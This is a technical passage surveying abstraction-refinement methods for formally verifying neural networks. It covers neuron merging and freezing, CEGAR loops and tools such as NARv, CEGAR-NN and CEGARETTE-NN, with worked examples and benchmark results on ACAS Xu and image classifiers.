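| Input | Original | Merged | v₁ frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 18 | 10 |

The highest output over the box is 10 for the original network, 18 for the merged one and 10 for the one with v₁ frozen. Freezing leaves the maximum unchanged here because v₁ has its highest value, 2, at the input where the output is largest. Freezing is exact for every input if the neuron is always inactive, since both of its bounds can then be 0.

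### Computing the bounds only once

Merging in one layer changes the values in later layers, so bounds computed for the original network may be wrong for the merged one. Recomputing them before every freeze would be slow. Liu and colleagues show that this is unnecessary, because freezing at the original bounds still gives an over-approximation of the original network.

For example, let x range from 0 to 1, and let u₁ = ReLU(x), u₂ = ReLU(2x), v = ReLU(u₁ + u₂) and y = v. Then v = 3x, which never exceeds 3. Merging u₁ and u₂ changes v to 4x, which reaches 4. If the tool then freezes v at the original bound of 3, the output is 3 for every input. This is lower than the merged network's output at x = 1, but it is never lower than the original output.

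A tool can merge and freeze neurons in any order and still rely on the original bounds. Liu and colleagues prove that any mixed sequence of merges and freezes produces the same network as a sequence with all the freezes first. In that sequence, the freezes can go from the last layer backwards. Freezing a neuron does not affect the layers before it, so the original bounds remain valid for every neuron not yet frozen.

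### Freezing every neuron gives the interval bound

Suppose a tool freezes every neuron in the last hidden layer at the bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP). A neuron in this layer is increasing if its outgoing weight is positive and decreasing if it is negative. The output therefore becomes the constant

b + Σ (positive weight × upper bound) + Σ (negative weight × lower bound),

where b is the output's bias. This is exactly how IBP computes its upper bound on the output. Freezing the earlier layers as well changes nothing, because no edge connects them to the output any more.

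Freezing any other complete layer of the split network gives the same number. It sets the layer's increasing copies to their upper bounds and its decreasing copies to their lower bounds, and evaluating the rest of the split network continues the IBP calculation from that layer.

Freezing only some neurons at their IBP bounds gives a network whose output never exceeds the IBP output bound, because freezing the remaining neurons could only raise it, up to that bound. A merged network's output, however, can exceed the IBP bound. In the example from Liu and colleagues, with both inputs between 0 and 1, IBP gives an upper bound of 2·2 + 6 = 10, but the merged network reaches 18, so even an exact analysis of the merged network would give a worse bound than IBP.

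Merging can also do much better than IBP, because a merged neuron still depends on the input. Take

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.1x) − ReLU(2x), for x between 0 and 1.

The true output is 0.1x, so it never exceeds 0.1. Merging the two increasing neurons gives 2·ReLU(1.1x) − ReLU(2x) = 0.2x, with a maximum of 0.2. IBP gives 1 + 1.1 − 0 = 2.1, because it ignores that all three neurons rise together. Freezing only the neuron with weight 1.1 gives 1.1 − x, with a maximum of 1.1.

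The result also depends on where the bounds come from. The tool by Liu and colleagues gets them from ReluVal, which can find narrower ranges than IBP. When the ranges are narrower, freezing neurons at their bounds raises the output less.

### Choosing between merging and freezing

Liu and colleagues choose each step by roughly estimating the loss it will cause. They take the midpoint of each neuron's bounds as its typical value V and start with the neuron with the smallest V, assuming that it contributes least to the output. They then compare the estimated loss from freezing this neuron with the estimated loss from merging it with each other neuron of the same sign in its layer.

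- For freezing, the loss is the distance between V and the constant.
- For merging, each of the two neurons contributes its V times the relative change in its incoming weights. The relative change is the sum of the absolute changes divided by the sum of the absolute original weights.

In the two-neuron example with inputs between 0 and 1, v₁ ranges from 0 to 2 and the other neuron, v₂, from 0 to 6, so their typical values are 1 and 3. The strategy starts with v₁. Freezing it gives a loss of 2 − 1 = 1. Merging would change the weights of v₁ from (1, −1) to (4, −1), a relative change of 3/2, and those of v₂ from (4, −3) to (4, −1), a relative change of 2/7. The estimated loss from merging is 1·3/2 + 3·2/7, or about 2.4, so the strategy freezes v₁.

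These estimates leave out the biases and the outgoing weights, so choosing by them may lead to a step that raises the output more than the alternative would. A bad choice makes the smaller network less precise but not unsound.

*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025) presents ARVerifier, a later tool that uses a broader measure of similarity to choose which neurons to merge. The measure combines the neurons' ranges, their values at specific inputs, their weights and the depth of their layer.

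### Merging to saturation

A tool can keep merging until no two neurons in the same layer have the same label. Elboher and colleagues call this abstraction to saturation. With their labels, at most four neurons remain in each hidden layer, one for each combination of pos or neg with inc or dec. At most two remain if the tool uses only the inc and dec labels.

For a query about a single score of an ACAS Xu network, merging by inc and dec alone would reduce the 300 hidden neurons to at most 12. With all four labels, the limit is 22 rather than 24, because in the last hidden layer every pos neuron is increasing and every neg neuron is decreasing. These limits hold however many copies the tool created when it split the neurons.

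Such small networks can be very imprecise. A merged neuron combines the largest weight from each input, even if no original neuron had more than one of those weights. Suppose a layer has 50 neurons that each copy a different input between 0 and 1, and the output adds them up. The true maximum is 50, and IBP finds it exactly. The merged neuron computes the sum of all 50 inputs and has an outgoing weight of 50, so the merged network has a maximum of 2,500.

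Elboher and colleagues also propose a more cautious alternative, indicator-guided abstraction. Before merging, the tool picks a finite set of permitted inputs, for instance at random. After each merge, it evaluates the smaller network on these inputs and stops merging if one of them violates the property. Any violation that does not occur in the original network is spurious, so further merging would only make the proof harder. Liu and colleagues use the same stopping rule when they combine merging and freezing.

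The rule can stop too late if the sample misses the inputs where the smaller network's output is highest. ARVerifier therefore generates its sample with adversarial attacks, which search for inputs that violate the property, instead of choosing inputs at random.

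## Refining a merged network, and what experiments have shown

When merging leads to a spurious counterexample, the tool has to undo some of the merges and try again. The time this takes depends on which merges it undoes, in what order, and how many times it repeats the process.

### The loop

Merging tools use counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a scheme that researchers had already applied to hand-written systems. For a query that asks whether N(x) > c is possible, the scheme has four steps:

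1. Merge neurons of the split network to get a smaller over-approximation N̄.
2. Run a verifier on N̄. If it returns UNSAT, the property holds for N and the loop ends.
3. If it returns a counterexample x, compute N(x). If N(x) > c, the counterexample is genuine and the loop ends.
4. Otherwise x is spurious. Undo at least one merge and go back to step 2.

Both answers are sound, because N̄ is an over-approximation and the tool checks x on N itself.

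The loop always ends if every call to the verifier ends. All the merging happens in step 1, so each time step 4 runs, fewer merges are left to undo. Once none are left, N̄ has the same output as N, and no counterexample can be spurious. But N̄ still has the neurons created by splitting, so for ACAS Xu it can have 1,200 hidden neurons instead of the original 300. Cohen and colleagues note that in extreme cases the repeated refinement takes longer than verifying the original network directly.

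### Choosing which merge to undo

The tool by Elboher and colleagues, which later papers call CEGAR-NN, uses the spurious counterexample x to choose which original neuron to separate from a merged one. For each original neuron inside a merged one, it multiplies the change in the neuron's value at x by the change in each incoming weight, and takes the largest product as the neuron's score. It then separates the neuron with the highest score.

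Their example of merging has the output

y = 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and the query is whether y > 35 is possible. Merging all three neurons gives 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), which reaches 48 at (1, 0). The original network outputs 25 there, so this counterexample is spurious. At (1, 0) the three neurons output 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron outputs 4.

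| Neuron separated | Score | Output at (1, 0) afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 3·3 = 9 | 33 |
| v₂ | 0 | 30 |
| v₃ | 2·2 = 4 | 40 |

The tool separates v₁. The new network never exceeds 33 on the box, so the verifier returns UNSAT in the second round.

Separating v₂ would have lowered the output further, although its score is 0. The merged neuron has exactly the weights of v₂, so merging did not change v₂ itself, but those weights make the other two neurons' values too high. With a threshold of 31, the loop would need a third round after separating v₁, whereas separating v₂ would prove the property immediately. Choosing the wrong neuron to separate makes verification slower but never makes the answer incorrect.

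NARv, the tool by Liu and colleagues, scores each merge or freeze that it could undo. For a frozen neuron, the score is the distance between the constant and the neuron's true value at x. For a merged neuron, the formula as printed compares the sum of the original neurons' values with the merged neuron's value. This score can also mislead, because if two neurons have values 0 and 4 and the merged neuron has value 4, the score is 0 even though merging raised one neuron from 0 to 4.

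The tools also differ in how much they undo per round. CEGAR-NN undoes one merge and calls the verifier again, which may return the same counterexample. NARv keeps undoing steps until the counterexample x no longer violates the property in the smaller network. Checking this after each step means evaluating the network once, which takes much less computation than another call to the verifier.

### Why the order of merges matters

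The order in which a tool merges neurons does not affect the result within one layer, but it can when the tool merges neurons in two neighbouring layers. Suppose v₁ and v₂ feed v₃ and v₄, and all four are increasing. Let the weights into v₃ be a from v₁ and b from v₂, and the weights into v₄ be c from v₁ and d from v₂. Once v₁ is merged with v₂ and v₃ with v₄, a single weight connects the two merged neurons.

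- If the tool merges v₁ and v₂ first, their outgoing weights add up to a + b and c + d. Merging v₃ and v₄ then takes the larger sum, max(a + b, c + d).
- If the tool merges v₃ and v₄ first, it takes the larger weight from each earlier neuron, max(a, c) and max(b, d). Merging v₁ and v₂ then adds these up.

The sum of maxima, max(a, c) + max(b, d), is never smaller than the maximum of sums, max(a + b, c + d), because it is at least a + b and at least c + d. With a = d = 1 and b = c = 0, the sum of maxima gives a weight of 2 and the maximum of sums gives a weight of 1.

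Suppose v₁ and v₂ both equal ReLU(x), and y = v₃ + v₄. For positive x, the original output is 2x. Merging the earlier layer first keeps it at 2x, while merging the later layer first gives 4x. The gap grows with the width of the layers. If each layer had 50 neurons, connected one to one by weights of 1, the weight between the merged neurons would be 1 if the earlier layer were merged first and 50 if the later layer were.

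Elboher and colleagues state that the merged network depends only on how the neurons are grouped, not on the order of merging. The example contradicts this, since the two results differ even though they group the neurons in the same way. The claim is correct when the neurons of the previous layer are still unmerged, which is the case their formula for the merged weights covers.

They also state that undoing a merge never raises the output. But suppose the tool has merged the earlier layer first, so the output is 2x. If it now separates v₁ and v₂ and computes the weights for the new grouping, v₃ and v₄ remain merged and the output rises to 4x, which makes the refined network less accurate.

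The loop remains sound because the new network still over-approximates the original, and it still ends because the groups keep getting smaller. But a refinement step may bring back counterexamples that an earlier network had excluded. Always merging the later layer first would make both of the original claims true, but the resulting network would be looser.

### Which steps a tool may undo

Undoing the merge of v₁ and v₂ on its own isn't well defined after v₃ and v₄ have merged, because the saved weights lead to neurons that no longer exist. Liu and colleagues pointed out that order matters and solved the problem by recording which steps depend on which others.

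Freezing causes a similar problem. In the earlier example, a merge in the layer before v changed v's value from 3x to 4x, and the tool froze v at its original upper bound of 3. If the tool unfreezes v while the earlier neurons are still merged, v is again 4x, which is 4 at x = 1 and exceeds the bound. The tool must therefore undo the merge before it unfreezes v.

NARv keeps these rules in a dependency graph. It first rearranges the steps into the equivalent sequence with all the freezes first, followed by the merges in their original order. In this sequence,

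- every step depends on all earlier freezes in later layers
- a merge also depends on the merges that produced its two neurons, and on all earlier merges in the layers directly before and after it.

The tool may undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it. Liu and colleagues prove that undoing steps this way never raises the merged network's output or takes it below the original network's. Undoing the steps in reverse order would also be safe, but the graph allows other orders. For example, if a tool has merged neurons only in the second and fifth hidden layers, it may undo either merge first.

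### First results on ACAS Xu

Elboher and colleagues compared CEGAR-NN, using Marabou (a successor to Reluplex) as its verifier, with Marabou running directly on the original networks. Each query had a 20-hour limit. One set of queries checked two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The other tested whether changing the normalised inputs by up to 0.1 could alter the network's advisory, for 20 inputs per network.

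| | CEGAR-NN | Marabou alone |
|---|---|---|
| Properties: solved, out of 90 | 58 | 35 |
| Properties: median time | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| Robustness: solved, out of 900 | 805 | 893 |
| Robustness: median time | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

The medians cover only the queries that both tools solved. Marabou alone solved all 805 robustness queries that CEGAR-NN solved with merging, plus 88 that CEGAR-NN did not. Merging made most of the robustness queries almost instant and some much slower, but the median reflects only the speedup.

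The reported times also include only Marabou's running time. Elboher and colleagues found the time spent choosing merges negligible compared with verification time, but that may not hold for queries that Marabou finishes in 0.026 seconds.

On the 90 property queries, the networks on which CEGAR-NN reached an answer had 385 neurons on average, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the original networks. Elboher and colleagues presume that the larger networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to verification time.

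They also compared merging to saturation with stopping at the first violation on a sample input. To their surprise, saturation was almost always faster.

### A faster tool and larger networks

Liu and colleagues compared NARv with both versions of CEGAR-NN on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each of four disturbance sizes. All the tools used Marabou, with a one-hour limit. The sizes in the table are the average number of hidden neurons in the networks on which each tool reached an answer.

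| Disturbance | NARv: solved | CEGAR-NN, samples: solved | CEGAR-NN, saturation: solved | NARv: size | CEGAR-NN, samples: size | CEGAR-NN, saturation: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 | 271 | 860 | 828 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 | 210 | 882 | 824 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 | 212 | 887 | 784 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 | 229 | 884 | 684 |

CEGAR-NN took between 12.6 and 27.6 times as long as NARv on average. These averages appear to count a timeout as one hour, so they understate the gap where CEGAR-NN often timed out. Saturation was slower than stopping at a sample violation for every disturbance size, contrary to the earlier result. The test shows that NARv improves on CEGAR-NN, but not that merging helps on ACAS Xu, because it did not include Marabou on the original networks.

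That question arises in their other tests, which used one MNIST network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and one CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 100. Liu and colleagues ran Marabou and Planet, another complete verifier, both alone and inside NARv. Each query had a ten-hour limit, and the table gives the number solved.

| Network and disturbance | Queries | Marabou | NARv with Marabou | Planet | NARv with Planet |
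|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.02 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| MNIST, 0.03 | 25 | 22 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| MNIST, 0.04 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| MNIST, 0.05 | 25 | 7 | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.002 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.003 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.004 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |

NARv never solved fewer queries than the verifier it used did alone. The average time fell most on MNIST with a disturbance of 0.03, from 7,085 to 972 seconds with Marabou and from 1,182 to 260 seconds with Planet. On the easiest MNIST queries, NARv with Marabou took longer than Marabou alone, 100 seconds instead of 60.

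The choice of verifier could matter more than merging. With a disturbance of 0.05 on MNIST, Planet alone solved all 25 queries in 1,276 seconds on average, while NARv with Marabou solved 20 and took 8,057 seconds. On CIFAR-10, Marabou did better than Planet. NARv also freezes neurons and gets their bounds from ReluVal, so its gains may come partly from these bounds.

### Why the reported network sizes differ

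In the robustness test by Elboher and colleagues, the networks on which CEGAR-NN reached an answer had 104.4 neurons on average. In the later comparison, its final networks had at least 684 hidden neurons on average.

We would expect the opposite, given several differences between the tests. Elboher and colleagues used a larger disturbance, which should produce more spurious counterexamples and so require more refinement. They also set a longer time limit, which gave the tool a chance to finish on larger networks, and they included inputs and outputs in their count.

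Leaving unsolved queries out of both averages doesn't explain the gap either. Even if all 95 queries that CEGAR-NN failed to solve in the first test had ended with 1,200 neurons, the average would be only about 220. In the later test with a disturbance of 0.01, the saturation version solved 98% of the queries, so its average of 828 covers nearly all of them.

Liu and colleagues cite the fourfold splitting as a main reason the networks are large. But CEGAR-NN splits neurons the same way in both tests, and after saturation it starts from at most four neurons per hidden layer. To reach an average of 828 neurons, it had to undo most of its merges.

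Liu and colleagues' queries may have been harder. Elboher and colleagues compared the chosen advisory only with the runner-up, and picked inputs where the chosen one was well ahead. Liu and colleagues describe their property as the advisory staying the same, which generally requires comparing it with all four alternatives. Combining four comparisons into one output adds a layer and gives the merged network more ways to produce a spurious counterexample. But they also say they used the same benchmark as the earlier paper, so this explanation is uncertain.

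Differences in the software or its settings are another possibility. Two later papers report running CEGAR-NN on 20 robustness properties for each of the 45 networks, with a two-hour limit and the same model of processor. CEGAR-NN timed out on 116 of 900 queries in the paper on residual reasoning by Elboher and colleagues, and on 501 of 898 in the paper by Cohen and colleagues, which has the same three authors and one more. We therefore can't combine or rank improvements over CEGAR-NN that come from different papers.

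### Reusing cases that the verifier has excluded

Each round of the loop normally starts the verification from scratch, even though the new network differs little from the previous one. The paper on residual reasoning presents a new tool, AR⁴, that reuses some of the earlier work. Marabou splits undecided ReLU neurons into active and inactive cases, as Reluplex does. AR⁴ records which cases contained no counterexample and skips related cases after a refinement.

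Suppose v is an increasing neuron made by merging v₁ and v₂, and the verifier finds no counterexample with v active. The tool then splits v back into v₁ and v₂. Elboher and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no counterexample in the refined network has both v₁ and v₂ active. Once the verifier assumes that v₁ is active, it can therefore set v₂ to inactive without checking the case where v₂ is active. For decreasing neurons, the same result holds with active and inactive swapped.

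The proof idea supports the stronger conclusion that, under the same conditions, the verifier could set both v₁ and v₂ to inactive. Since the previous layer's values are not negative, the weighted sum of the merged neuron v is at least as large as those of v₁ and v₂. If either neuron is active, v is therefore active too, and a counterexample in the refined network would also be a counterexample in the case that the verifier has already excluded.

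The conditions require both searches to have made the same assumptions about the earlier layers and the other neurons in the same layer. The verifier must also have assumed that, in all later layers, every increasing neuron is active and every decreasing neuron is inactive, so that the higher values in the merged network cannot move a later neuron out of its assumed case. For a neuron in an early layer, the verifier can meet the conditions only after many case splits.

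The tests covered the 900 robustness queries and 180 queries about four safety properties.

| | AR⁴ | CEGAR-NN |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts, out of 1,080 | 102 | 125 |
| Queries solved more quickly | 188 | 119 |
| Queries that only this tool solved | 28 | 5 |
| Average number of search states | 5.6 | 7.2 |

The search trees were already small, so there were few cases to skip. Keeping the records took an average of 82 seconds out of a total of 885. AR⁴ also needs access to the verifier's internals, while the basic loop works with any sound and complete verifier that returns counterexamples.

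### Raising the threshold along with the output

Cohen and colleagues try to avoid spurious counterexamples by changing the query as well as the network. If merging raises the output by at least d for every permitted input, the tool can raise the threshold from c to c + d. A proof that the merged output never exceeds c + d still shows that the original output never exceeds c.

In their example, the output is 34x for positive x, and merging the two hidden neurons makes it 70x. For x between 20 and 21 and a threshold of 800, the original output is at most 714, so the property holds. The merged output is at least 1,400, so every input is a spurious counterexample. The two outputs differ by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686, so the tool raises the threshold by this amount to 1,486. The merged output never exceeds 1,470, so the verifier returns UNSAT without any refinement.

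Their tool, CEGARETTE-NN, sets d = l − u if this is positive and d = 0 otherwise, where l is a lower bound on the merged output and u is an upper bound on the original output. This choice has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. When d is positive, the verifier can return UNSAT only if u already proves the property for the original network. UNSAT means that the merged output never exceeds c + l − u. Since that output is never below l, we have l ≤ c + l − u, and therefore u ≤ c. In the example, u is 714, which is below 800, so merging was unnecessary.

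If u is above c, raising the threshold changes nothing, because either d is 0 or the merged output exceeds both the old and new thresholds for every input. A tool that bounded the difference between the two outputs separately at each x would not have this limitation. For example, if merging added exactly 10 to every output, such a tool could raise the threshold by 10 without losing any accuracy.

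The tests used ACAS Xu with a two-hour limit, and three networks for handwritten digits with a three-day limit. The table gives the number of queries solved.

| Network | CEGAR-NN | CEGARETTE-NN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 397 | 851 |
| Digits, 5 hidden layers, 144 neurons | 396 | 576 |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers, 320 neurons | 230 | 718 |
| Digits, 15 hidden layers, 224 neurons | 595 | 529 |

Cohen and colleagues attribute the 65% rise in the total to the raised thresholds, but the argument above suggests that much of it comes from bounding the original network. Their comparison of bounding methods on ACAS Xu fits this reading. CEGARETTE-NN solved 397 queries with interval bound propagation, the same number as CEGAR-NN. It solved 851 with symbolic bounds and 833 with DeepPoly. Among the ACAS Xu queries both tools solved, CEGAR-NN was faster on 272 and CEGARETTE-NN on 115.

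### Cutting connections in convolutional networks

Image classifiers often contain convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer and all neurons share the same weights. Merging tools built for fully connected networks cannot use this structure. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, keep the refinement loop but replace merging with another way to shrink the network.

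Their tool, Cnn-Abs, computes bounds for a chosen set of neurons, deletes the edges into them and treats the neurons as extra inputs that can take any value within those bounds. It then removes every earlier neuron that no longer has a path to the output. This is an over-approximation because the neurons' true values always lie within their bounds. To refine the network, the tool restores some of the deleted edges and any neurons that those edges reconnect to the output.

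Cutting a neuron resembles freezing it but doesn't require a sign, because a cut neuron keeps its whole interval instead of one end. If the neuron is increasing, cutting and freezing give the same maximum, because the cut network reaches its maximum with the neuron at its upper bound. However, cutting adds an extra input to the network for each cut neuron.

Cutting discards the relation between a neuron and the real inputs. In an example from Ostrovsky and colleagues, the output is always 0 for x between −1 and 1, but after one cut it can reach 2. A bound of 2 is still enough to prove that the output stays below 5, but the cut produces a spurious counterexample to the claim that it stays below 1.

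Convolutional layers suit this method because each neuron feeds only a few others, so removing a few neurons can disconnect many earlier ones. In a fully connected layer, every neuron feeds the whole next layer, so Ostrovsky and colleagues expect the number of removed neurons to be negligible. In their tests with Marabou, the method reduced running time by 15.7% on average and by 24.6% at the median, and increased the number of solved queries by 13%. The tool also uses new linear bounds for max-pooling layers.

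### What the leading verifiers use now

All these experiments measure improvements over verifiers that are now old. Planet dates from 2017 and Marabou from 2019, and the experiments with NARv, AR⁴, CEGARETTE-NN and Cnn-Abs all appeared in 2022. The 13 tools in Ladner and colleagues' results table for the 2026 verification competition include neither of these verifiers and none of the merging tools.

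The leading tools instead compute linear bounds on a GPU and combine them with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, adds cutting planes, extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds. For smaller networks, it can pass the problem and the bounds from α-CROWN to a mixed-integer programming solver. Its developers' description does not mention merging neurons.

The time limits are also shorter. The 2026 rules allowed at most six hours for all the queries of one benchmark together, or an average of at most 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu queries, compared with 20 hours per query in the first CEGAR-NN tests. The hardware is different too, since the eight highest-placed tools all ran on machines with a GPU.

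The range of test problems has also grown. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks (16 regular and 9 extended), whereas the experiments on sign-based merging cover ACAS Xu and a few small image classifiers.

Because CEGAR-NN and NARv treat the verifier as a black box, a developer could combine them with a current verifier. None of the merging papers tested this with α,β-CROWN. Each bound calculation would take less computation on a smaller network, but every spurious counterexample would require another verifier run.

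## Merging neurons without using signs

Merging by sign starts from a split network, which can have up to twice as many neurons as the original. Several tools merge the original neurons directly instead. Without signs, neither a higher nor a lower value is safe for a merged neuron, so these tools have to bound the error in both directions. Most of them replace some weights or biases with intervals, so the merged network gives a range of outputs for each input.

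### Interval weights

In *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020) divide each hidden layer into groups and replace each group with one neuron. The weight between two merged neurons is the interval from the smallest to the largest weight between the two groups, with both ends multiplied by the number of neurons in the earlier group. In their example, edges with weights 7, 8, 10 and 11 connect two groups of two neurons, so the merged edge has the weight 2·[7, 11] = [14, 22]. The merged bias is the interval from the smallest to the largest bias in the group.

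The multiplication is necessary because two neurons that each have the value 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 give an output of 2, while one such neuron gives only 1.

The soundness proof gives the merged neuron the average value v̄ of its group. If the n original neurons have values vᵢ and outgoing weights wᵢ, the merged edge needs a weight w with w·v̄ = Σwᵢvᵢ. When no vᵢ is negative, the sum lies between n·min(wᵢ)·v̄ and n·max(wᵢ)·v̄, so the interval from n·min(wᵢ) to n·max(wᵢ) contains such a weight. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state this step for all real numbers, but it fails for the values 1 and −1 with the weights 1 and 2, where the average is 0 and the sum is −1. The method is still sound because it merges only ReLU neurons, whose values are never negative.

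The price of bounding both sides shows in the three-neuron example from the section on merging by sign,

y = 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 3·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) + 4·ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂).

The merged neuron has incoming weights [1, 4] and [−3, −1] and outgoing weight 3·[3, 5] = [9, 15]. At (1, 0) its value lies between 1 and 4, so the output lies between 9 and 60. The true output is 25, and merging by sign gives 48. The upper outgoing weight is 15, not the sum 12, because it multiplies the average value of the original neurons. If only the neuron with weight 5 is active, the output is 15 times that average.

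Interval weights have an advantage when inputs can be negative. For ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(4x + 2) at x = −1, the true output is 1, but merging by sign without a corrected bias gives 0. Interval weights give a range from 0 to 2, which includes the true output.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's mixed-integer encoding loses this advantage. It computes the lower bound of each sum from the lowest weights and the upper bound from the highest, but for a negative input the highest weights give the lower bound and the lowest give the upper. At x = −1 the constraints require the merged neuron to be at least 1 and at most 0, so the solver would treat this input as impossible. Shifting the inputs so that none is negative avoids the problem.

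They tested the method on ACAS Xu with 2 to 32 merged neurons, using 30 random groupings for each size. The solver Gurobi finished on the merged networks but not on the original, although its running time rose steeply with the size of the merged network. With only two merged neurons, the upper bound on the output varied by a factor of two depending on how the neurons were grouped.

### Clustering neurons that behave alike on data

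*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) runs a set of inputs through the network, lists each neuron's values, and uses k-means clustering to group neurons with similar lists. It keeps only the neuron closest to the centre of each cluster, called the representative, and leaves that neuron's incoming weights unchanged. The representative's new outgoing weights are the sums of the cluster's outgoing weights. A search picks the number of clusters in each layer so that the network's accuracy stays above a chosen limit.

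The merged network is an ordinary network without intervals, but it does not over-approximate the original. To transfer a proof to the original network, Ashok and colleagues compute bounds on the merged network with DeepPoly and widen them by ε, the largest distance between a neuron and its representative. This step, as published, has two gaps.

- They measure ε only on the data. If the only data point is x = 0, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) both have the value 0 there, so ε = 0. At x = 1 their sum is 3, but the merged network gives 2·ReLU(x) = 2.
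- Their proof assumes that a cluster's outgoing weights to a given neuron all have the same sign. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(1.1x) with x between 0 and 1, the merged weight is 1 − 1 = 0. The widened bounds are then exactly 0, although the output reaches −0.1.

They also give a simpler error formula for disturbed inputs, which multiplies all the weight matrices before taking absolute values. This lets opposing paths cancel as they would in a linear network. For ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the product of the weight matrices is 0, so the formula gives an error of 0, but the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1.

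A tool can fix both gaps in the transfer step by bounding the error from merging. For each removed neuron m, it computes an interval Dₘ that contains m's value minus its representative's value for every permitted input. If m had weight wₘ to a neuron in the next layer, the tool adds wₘ·Dₘ to that neuron's bias. The sum of these intervals contains the whole error, whatever the signs of the weights.

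This can be very precise. Take

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.1x) − ReLU(2x), for x between 0 and 1,

with ReLU(x) representing the first two neurons. The difference between them lies in [0, 0.1], so the merged output is 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) + [0, 0.1] = [0, 0.1]. The upper bound of 0.1 is the true maximum, while merging by sign gives 0.2. But the tool needs a method that takes into account that both neurons depend on x, because IBP bounds their difference only by [−1, 1.1].

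In experiments by Ashok and colleagues, clustering removed a larger share of neurons from wider networks. On MNIST, with six hidden layers and at most a 1% loss of accuracy, it removed 5.7% of the neurons from a network with 50 neurons per layer and 61.7% from one with 1,000. It could remove far fewer if the bounds had to carry over to the original network. The table shows results for 200 images and a network with six layers of 300 neurons.

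| Neurons removed | Images counted as verified | Time |
|---|---|---|
| none | 197 | 48 min |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 15.3% | 190 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

Because of the gaps in the transfer step, the counts for the merged networks are not proofs about the original network. A valid ε would be at least as large as the measured one, so fewer images might pass.

### Moving the ranges of neurons into a bias

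In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) use interval biases without a representative. They compute a range for each neuron over the permitted inputs and delete the neurons they want to merge. Each neuron in the next layer receives an interval bias equal to the sum of the deleted neurons' ranges, each multiplied by its weight. This is sound because the deleted neurons' contribution always lies in that interval. The argument doesn't depend on the activation function, so it covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

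Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, give an example with five hidden neurons and one output. Three of the neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and the outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5. Deleting them adds

1·[0, 0] + 1·[0, 0] − 5·[0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45]

to the output's bias. The other two neurons remain and still depend on the input. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1) they contribute 0.7, so the merged output lies between 0.15 and 0.25. The original output there is 0.2.

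Freezing would keep only one end of this interval. The neuron with weight −5 is labeled decreasing, so to compute an upper bound on the output, a tool freezes it at 0.09 and adds −0.45. To compute a lower bound, the tool swaps the labels, freezes the neuron at 0.11 and adds −0.55. The interval bias contains both values, so a tool can use the interval without knowing the sign.

In deeper networks, an exact verifier can get a tighter bound from interval biases than from freezing. In the running example, y = ReLU(v) − 2·ReLU(v − 1), suppose a neuron a with a range of 0 to 2 feeds v through a weight of 1. Deleting a gives v the interval bias [0, 2]. Then v can take any value in that range, but both terms of y use the same value, so y never exceeds 1. Freezing requires splitting a and v first. It then sets a⁺ to 2 and a⁻ to 0, which gives v⁺ = 2, v⁻ = 0 and an upper bound of 2 on y.

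If the tool deletes v instead, the two methods give the same upper bound. The two neurons that received v's output now have separate interval biases, so one can behave as if v were 2 while the other behaves as if v were 0. With the same ranges and deleted neurons, interval biases never give a looser upper bound than freezing, because freezing uses the least favourable end of each bias interval.

### Choosing which neurons to delete

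Ladner and Althoff group neurons into "merge buckets". Each bucket contains the neurons whose whole range lies within a tolerance δ of the bucket's centre. For sigmoid networks they use the centres 0 and 1, because many sigmoid neurons stay close to one of these values. For ReLU networks they use 0. For convolutional networks they use the midpoints of the neurons' ranges, since neighbouring pixels often have similar values.

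The soundness proof doesn't require the neurons in a bucket to resemble each other. The error depends only on their weights and the widths of their ranges, so deleting a single neuron with a narrow range adds no more error than deleting it together with similar ones.

Their algorithm reduces the network during verification. At each layer, it computes ranges with one step of interval arithmetic, deletes neurons, and then applies the slower, more precise bounding method to the remaining neurons. It first keeps a very small share of the neurons. If the proof fails, it tries again with more, up to the full network.

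The table shows how tolerance affected a sigmoid and a ReLU network with six layers of 200 neurons. "Verified" is the share of images provable on the original network that were still provable after merging.

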